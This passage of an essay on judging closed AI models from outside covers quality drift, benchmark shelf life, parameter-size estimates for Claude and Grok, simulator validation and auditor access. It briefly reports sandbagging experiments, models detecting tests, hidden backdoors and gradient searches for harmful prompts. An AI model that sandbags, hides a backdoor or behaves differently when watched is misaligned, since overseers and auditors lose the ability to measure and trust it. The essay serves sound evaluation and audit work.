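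Anthropic's own evaluations missed what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. An ordinary test would also struggle to detect the problem because so few requests were affected overall. Suppose a misdirected request cut accuracy from 84% to 42%. With 0.8% of requests affected, overall accuracy would fall by a third of a percentage point, and detecting that would take about 190,000 questions before the change and as many after. In the worst hour, accuracy would fall by nearly seven points, and about 540 questions before and after would be enough, but only if the evaluator was testing during that hour.

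Users noticed because the fault was unevenly spread. Once a request went to the wrong server, follow-up requests usually did too, so some people got one bad answer after another while others saw nothing wrong. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one misdirected message. The share of requests misdirected also varied by service, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's version and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

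User complaints are weak evidence of what has changed in a model, as the argument over GPT-4 showed, but in this case they were the first sign that something had changed. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters and promised to test its live systems continuously. It also says it never lowers quality to cope with demand, but outsiders cannot verify this.

### How long a statement about the best model lasts

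Even if no service ever drifted, successors would soon make a statement about the best model out of date. A rough shelf life is

shelf life = uncertainty of the estimate ÷ pace of progress

An estimate no longer describes the best model once the best score has risen by more than the estimate's uncertainty. If the uncertainty is about 3 points and the best score rises 14 points a year, this takes about two and a half months.

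| Pace (index points a year) | Uncertain by 3 points | Uncertain by 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2.6 months | 4.3 months |
| 20 | 1.8 months | 3.0 months |
| 28 | 1.3 months | 2.1 months |

Three points is a realistic figure. Epoch AI scored Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4. That was the best score in November 2025. A year later, Fable 5.2 scored 174, which was 20 points higher, though Epoch AI changed its method in between. The middle row may therefore be the best guide to late 2026.

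The same data can be used to check the formula. In April 2025 o3 had the best score, 146.8. GPT-5 was the first model to beat that by more than 3 points, 3.7 months later in August. GPT-5's score of 150.0 lasted 3.4 months, until Gemini 3 Pro. Both scores lasted longer than the formula predicts at 14 points a year, because the best score rose more slowly during those months and rose in jumps. A statement about the best model can therefore stay accurate for months and then become outdated on the day of a release.

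A more precise estimate goes out of date sooner. If the uncertainty were reduced from 3 points to 1, the estimate would be outdated in less than a month, even at the slowest pace in the table. A few thousand extra test questions may therefore not be worthwhile for someone who only wants to describe the frontier.

Negative statements go out of date most easily. "No model can do this task" becomes false as soon as one model succeeds. A claim about one dated version, such as "this model did the task on 3 December", stays true even if later work finds a better way to prompt that version, because the new result adds to the old one without contradicting it. The claim still becomes less useful as customers move to newer models and the company withdraws the old one.

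### Version, date and expiry

An estimate that others will rely on should come with enough information to tell when it has expired. Here is an invented example.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Exact dated name, company, API or chatbot, reasoning setting |
| Date of test | 1 to 3 December 2026 |
| Result | 84% of 1,440 questions, ± 2 points |
| Normal variation | 3% of answers differ when the same version answers twice |
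| Expiry | Mid-February 2027 for any claim about the best model |
| Retest after | A drift alarm, an announced change, a better prompting method or a successor |

Abraham and Bucknall propose that regulators require a full new evaluation after a large change in capability or refusals, updated documentation after measurable drift, and disclosure by the company when a component such as a filter or hidden instruction changes. Their numerical thresholds are only illustrations. An outside analyst can also use the first two kinds of change as triggers, but usually can't see component changes. Eight of the nine companies kept a public changelog, but only two marked changes that affected safety.

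The analyst can also watch for indirect signs, such as a sudden change in speed or a cluster of similar complaints. Companies sometimes post notices of faults. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an entry on its public status page, added Claude 3 Opus to its list of affected models on 12 September. Anyone who had tested that model in the preceding weeks had a reason to repeat the test.

An analyst can run a cheap drift test every day and the full evaluation only when the drift test detects a change. The analyst should also run the full evaluation on an open model stored on their own computer. That model stays the same, so if its score changes, the fault is in the evaluation. Before starting, the analyst should read the company's terms, since six of the nine companies had clauses that ban or could discourage independent benchmarking.

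*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends that businesses building on a closed model treat it like any other outside software and test each update before adopting it. This works only if the old version stays available while they test. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2023 that OpenAI kept old versions for only a few months.

Another company may sometimes still offer a model after its developer withdraws it. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, but Amazon listed it for another 143 days. A copy on another company's servers may have different filters or less precise parameters, so an analyst should repeat part of the original test before relying on it. Replicate, which hosts models, labels each version with a code calculated from its contents and keeps old versions available, so a customer can confirm that the files are identical. None of the nine developers offered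 anything similar. For their models, the analyst's best protection is to save every prompt, setting and full answer from the original test, so that later analysts can compare a new model's answers with the old ones even after the old model is withdrawn.

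## Checking whether an outside estimate can be believed

Readers of an estimate of a closed system usually can't repeat all the work behind it, but a few questions can help them tell a careful estimate from a guess.

| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Has anyone tried the method on systems whose design is public? | Otherwise nobody knows how far it usually misses |
| Is the unknown system within the range of those systems? | Errors on small models say little about one ten times as large |
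| Do independent methods agree? | Four estimates of the Backfire's range agreed because they shared the same assumptions |
| Does the estimate come with a range? | The range shows which decisions the estimate can support |
| Which assumption changes the answer most? | Extra checking is most useful there |
| Who gains from the answer? | An interested party may be right, but its work needs a closer look |
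| What observation would prove it wrong? | An estimate that fits every outcome predicts nothing |

If nobody has tried the method on known systems, the estimate is a guess, however good the other answers are.

### Claude Opus 4.6 on the checklist

The revised *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 has about 1.6 trillion parameters, based on how many questions about obscure facts it answers correctly. Bojie Li tested the method on open models by leaving one at a time out of the reference set, and found a median fold error of 1.48×. This test was slightly too easy because each model's close relatives stayed in the set. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B both came out roughly four times too large, which suggests that related models share errors. Leaving out whole families would give a better idea of the likely error for Claude, which has no relatives in the set.

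The largest open model in the set, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, the same as the estimate for Opus 4.6. That estimate is therefore at the edge of the tested range, and the upper half of its 90% band is outside that range.

Several other estimates exist for comparison. One is by Alan Thompson, an independent analyst who sells access to a large table of model sizes.

| Estimate | Evidence | Total parameters |
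|---|---|---|
| Li, April version | Obscure facts | 5.3 trillion (1.8 to 15.6) |
| Li, revised version | Obscure facts | 1.6 trillion (0.5 to 5.1) |
| Thompson | Price, test scores, chips, rumours and private contacts | About 5 trillion |
| Nikolić | Famous texts | At least 0.4 trillion |
| Nesov, for the Opus 4 series | Hardware, price and Anthropic's compute disclosure | 3.6 trillion, if an eighth are active |
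| Premoli and colleagues | Price | 46 trillion (14 to 150) |

Thompson (2026) wrote on his methods page that his estimate of 5 trillion matched Li's April figure, and that he grades an estimate more highly when independent signals agree. Li then revised his method, and the match disappeared. Two numbers can agree by accident when one comes from a faulty calculation, so a reader should check each method before counting their agreement as evidence.

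The price regression's figure is completely inconsistent with Li's revised range of 0.5 to 5.1 trillion, but it is extrapolated far beyond the regression's data. Thompson's and Nesov's figures both fall within Li's range, and Nikolić's lower bound is compatible with it. Nesov's figure is the most useful support because it doesn't depend on what the model remembers. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* is less independent, since unusual training data could skew the results of both memory tests.

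Li's choices about scoring and calibration can greatly change his estimates. In a comment on *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, the post that found the faults in his April version, he listed results under ten combinations of scoring rule and reference set. His estimates for the closely related Opus 4.7 ranged from 1.7 to 3.6 trillion. The lowest came from not penalising wrong answers, the rule he later adopted. The revised paper puts Opus 4.7 at 0.74 trillion, so other changes between the two versions must have more than halved the estimate.

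Li's critics tried a penalty of a quarter of a point and got an R² of 0.925, higher than his, but the sizes it gave for closed models seemed too low to them. Rejecting a rule for that reason is risky because it lets the analyst's prior belief about the answer influence the choice of method.

Li is chief scientist of a company that makes an AI assistant, and has no obvious stake in whether Claude is large or small. But he argues that models are still growing, and large estimates support that view. He admitted that he produced the first version of the paper in about four days with AI agents and published it without outside review. He published the code, accepted the criticism and revised the paper, which is a good reason to trust the second version more than the first.

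If the estimate's stated range is right, any parameter count Anthropic publishes for Opus 4.6 should fall between 0.5 and 5.1 trillion. Outsiders can test the estimate sooner by giving the model new questions about different people and places, which Li says his procedure can produce in a few hours of computing. If Opus 4.6 scored eight points higher or lower on the new set, the central estimate would move by a factor of about 3.2, to one end of the current range. For now, a range of half a trillion to five trillion is believable, but the method isn't precise enough to support a single figure of 1.6 trillion.

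### How the Pentagon checks its copies of foreign weapons

American forces test jammers and train pilots against simulators that imitate foreign air-defence radars. The builders often have no real radar to copy, so they work from intelligence estimates. The Pentagon has a formal procedure for deciding whether to trust a simulator. In verification, engineers check that the simulator does what its designers specified. In validation, they compare it with the foreign weapon and record the differences, so that testers can allow for them. In accreditation, officials certify that the simulator is acceptable for one specific test.

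The best evidence for validating an estimate comes from taking apart and testing real foreign equipment, as specialists did with the MiG-25 in Japan. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Use of Foreign Materiel Exploitation Results* (1997) put spending on this work at about $117 million in fiscal 1996. The Army needed 13 simulated systems for tests between 1995 and 1998. It had data from real equipment for eight and had validated six of those, along with three of the five for which it had no such data. Without the real weapon, engineers can show only that a simulator matches the intelligence estimate, which may be wrong.

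Many simulators didn't match even the estimate. GAO's *Electronic Warfare* (1988), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, compared 46 simulators of Soviet air defences with current intelligence and found that 35 differed substantially. One Air Force simulator had about a third of the estimated power of the radar it imitated.

A radar's echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so a simulator with a third of the real radar's power has 0.76 times its range (the fourth root of one third). The error is worse when the target carries a jammer. The jamming signal travels only one way and weakens with the square of the distance, so the range at which a radar can detect the target through the jamming grows with the square root of the radar's power. A third of the power then gives 0.58 times the range. If the simulator first detected a jamming bomber at 10 km, the real radar could detect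 it at about 17 km, other things being equal.

People who read the test results often had no way to know about the simulators' faults. The Air Force's report on the ALQ-131, a jammer that protects the F-16 fighter, drew conclusions about the jammer's effectiveness without mentioning those faults. The Navy tested a radar warning receiver against eight simulators that differed substantially from the Soviet systems they simulated. Its report mentioned the simulators as a general limitation but described none of the differences.

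While an Army centre was developing a simulator of the Soviet SA-8 missile system, the intelligence behind the design changed significantly. The centre kept the old design to save time and money, then accepted two simulators at $5 million each. Forces used them for four years before the centre decided to spend another $3.1 million on corrections, and nobody had validated the corrected version when GAO testified in 1987. GAO blamed weak internal controls, since the officials who developed a simulator could also decide to accept it.

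After GAO's *DOD Simulations* was published, the Pentagon told a joint committee to develop standard validation criteria, according to GAO's record of the recommendation. It did not act on GAO's related suggestion to consider requiring a statement about validation in every report of a simulation's results.

By 1997 the Naval Air Systems Command had validated only 11 of its 41 simulators. New data from real equipment then showed that two of the 11 no longer represented the current threat. This shows that a validation can become outdated, but two in 11 isn't an error rate, because new data may not have arrived for all 11. The Air Force had no rule for when to repeat a validation, though it was drafting criteria. More recently, the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) was still calling for investment to keep simulation validations up to date.

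Accreditation for a single purpose would suit AI estimates too. The estimated size range for Opus 4.6 is good enough to conclude that the model is probably larger than Llama 3.1 405B, but not to decide whether it is larger than DeepSeek V4 Pro, because the central estimate equals DeepSeek's size.

### Grok models whose size came out

Developers rarely disclose the size of a model that outsiders have already tried to estimate. The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* reports that Elon Musk's xAI did so in August 2025, when it released the model's weights for download. In *Parameter Scale of Grok-2*, a user named kimjohn counted 269.5 billion parameters, 115 billion of them active for each token.

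That November, Musk told an investment conference that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* reports that this was double the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4, which puts each at 3 trillion.

The table compares these figures with outside ones. Thompson's estimate for Grok 2 comes from *Grok*, an older page on his site, and the lower figure for Grok 4 comes from *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, a DeepLearning.AI article.

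| Model | Outside figure | Disclosed size | Fold error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 600 billion (Thompson) | 269.5 billion | 2.2× too high |
| Grok 3 | 3 trillion (Thompson) | 3 trillion | None |
| Grok 3 | 2.1 trillion (Li, revised) | 3 trillion | 1.4× too low |
| Grok 4 | 3 trillion (Thompson) | 3 trillion | None |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion (DeepLearning.AI) | 3 trillion | 1.8× too low |
| Grok 4 | 2.0 trillion (Li, revised) | 3 trillion | 1.5× too low |

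Thompson presents Grok 3 and Grok 4 as the clearest test of his method. They count as one success, because he gave Grok 4 the same size as Grok 3 after xAI said it had built Grok 4 by training Grok 3 further. He also has private contacts at several AI companies, and outsiders can't tell how much they contributed to any figure. His methods page leaves out the Grok 2 estimate, which missed by slightly more than the factor of two that he treats as a wide margin. Anyone judging an estimator's record should also look for old predictions that the estimator doesn't display.

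Both of Li's 90% ranges include 3 trillion. He published them after Musk's statement, so they weren't blind predictions, but he didn't use either model to fit his line.

The 3 trillion figure is itself a round number that a chief executive gave to investors, who might be impressed by a large model. Counting the weights would show whether it is right. Musk promised in August 2025 to publish Grok 3's weights in about six months, and TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) reports that he repeated the promise in February.

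Grok 2's weights also show that the share of a model's parameters active for each token can be much larger than the eighth that is commonly assumed. About 43% of Grok 2's parameters are active, because each token uses two of the model's eight experts plus many parameters that every token uses. An analyst who had correctly worked out the 115 billion active parameters from speed or price, but assumed they were an eighth of the network, would have estimated the total at 920 billion, which is 3.4 times too high.

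These cases cover only two separately trained networks from one company, too few to establish a typical error. But they fit the view that a good outside estimate of total size is often within a factor of about two of the true value, and that a much more precise claim needs unusual evidence.

### What more access buys

Auditors with more access can measure some things directly instead of estimating them. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish several levels of access and argue that auditors who can only send inputs and read outputs will miss too much.

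| Access | What the evaluator can use | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Test scores, and rough estimates of size |
| Grey-box | Some internal values, such as token probabilities | Width, and more sensitive drift tests |
| White-box | Parameters, internal activity and further training | An exact parameter count, and stronger searches for hidden behaviour |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and internal test results | Training compute, and checks for leaked test questions |

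The last level concerns the company's records and staff more than the model, and an evaluator can have it without seeing the weights.

White-box access makes it much easier to search for a prompt that triggers bad behaviour. Suppose an evaluator wants to improve a 20-token prompt by changing one token, and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. There are about 2 million possible changes, and a black-box evaluator has to try them one at a time. An evaluator who has the model's parameters can calculate gradients, which show how a small change in each input would affect the answer. One calculation gives an approximate ranking of all 2 million changes, and the evaluator then tries only the most promising few hundred.

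The evaluator can also train the model further, which was the most reliable way to recover hidden ability in the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging experiment. But Goldwasser and colleagues showed that, for one special kind of network, a dishonest maker can hide a backdoor even from someone who has all the parameters.

Companies worry that giving auditors wider access will let someone steal the model. Casper and colleagues describe ways to reduce this risk, such as letting auditors run their own calculations on the company's computers without copying the weights, or having them work on site under contract. They also want auditors to state what access they had, because finding no problem after a week of prompting means much less than finding none after a month with the weights.

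The case for black-box testing is partly practical. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls this kind of testing the minimum that an informative audit needs. An auditor can use it to test new situations instead of relying on the company's account of old ones. The same test can compare several companies' products because it works whatever is inside the model. It also carries less risk than giving the auditor the model's weights.

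The paper goes too far in claiming that results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. GPT-4o behaved differently through its API and in its chat window, and some models can detect when they are being tested. But the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. The second leaves open when auditors need stronger access, and Casper and colleagues want to supplement black-box tests, not replace them.

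Another advantage of black-box evidence is that anyone can check it. Two outsiders found the faults in Li's first paper because he had published his questions and code. They needed no permission from OpenAI or Anthropic. An evaluator inside a company sees better evidence, but outsiders usually can't find that evaluator's mistakes.

### Who can get inside

Until recently, an outsider could get this kind of access only if the company agreed. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 depended on the company's consent. Government testers in Britain and the United States have also relied mainly on voluntary agreements with developers. A company that can end an arrangement has some influence over it, even if the company never interferes with a conclusion.

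The European Union has stronger powers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the maker of a general-purpose model. If the documents aren't enough, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. It can also appoint independent experts to examine the model. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules apply to models on the European market, so they may not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research.

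California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Officials therefore learn something about unreleased models, but the law doesn't give outside evaluators a right to test them.

Neither kind of access solves the problem of redaction. Because Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence, readers have to trust METR's judgment about pages they can't see. Even a careful reviewer can make a mistake like Li's, and redaction may hide it.

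Reviewers can reduce this dependence on trust by giving two estimates, one from public evidence alone and one from everything they saw. METR's report comes close to this, since the public index data alone gave nearly the same speed-up as its overall estimate. Its claim that AI caused most of the speed-up depends much more on the hidden evidence, so readers should treat that claim more cautiously than the speed estimate. A second reviewer with the same access could also write down an estimate before seeing the first one. If the two estimates were similar, the public would have better evidence without seeing any secrets.

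### Can policy rest on outside estimates?

Critics of outside estimates have a strong case. Published estimates of Opus 4.6's size range from half a trillion to 150 trillion parameters. Nesov's estimate of compute for the Opus 4 series crossed California's threshold within a day of Anthropic's disclosure. A claim about the best model may be out of date in two or three months, while a law can take years to pass. Developers could exploit a rule based on such estimates, for example by training a model to refuse obscure questions so that it looks smaller. A company could fairly object to a fine based on an estimate with a tenfold range.

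The argument for using outside estimates despite their errors is that officials often need to know only whether a model is above or below a threshold. If the errors behind Li's 90% range follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about 67% of estimates should be within a factor of two of the truth. In his test on open models, 72% were, so the bell curve is a reasonable approximation, and officials can use it to estimate the chance that a model is above the threshold.

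| Central estimate compared with the threshold | Chance that size is above it | Chance that training compute is above it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| 2 times | 84% | 69% |
| 5 times | 99% | 87% |
| 10 times | Over 99% | 95% |

The last column assumes that the analyst calculates compute from size, which squares the error, so a 3.2× error in size becomes about a 10× error in compute. The real chances are less certain, because the analyst must also guess the share of active parameters and the amount of training text. The highest figures in the middle column are also slightly too high, because the estimates for two of Li's 93 open models were off by a factor of six or more, about twice as many as the bell curve predicts.

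An 84% chance would be a good reason to ask for a company's records but a poor basis for punishing it. A regulator with the legal power to see those records, such as the European Commission, can use an outside estimate to decide which company to ask first, then base any penalty on the company's own audited figures. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of three may then create some paperwork for a company. If officials also check some companies at random, a developer gains little by making its model look smaller.

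A foreign laboratory may refuse all access, leaving governments to choose between an outside estimate and no estimate. Officials can still avoid making a rule depend on the exact number. The negotiators who argued over the Backfire bomber never agreed on its range, and settled instead on a condition about equipment for refuelling in the air.
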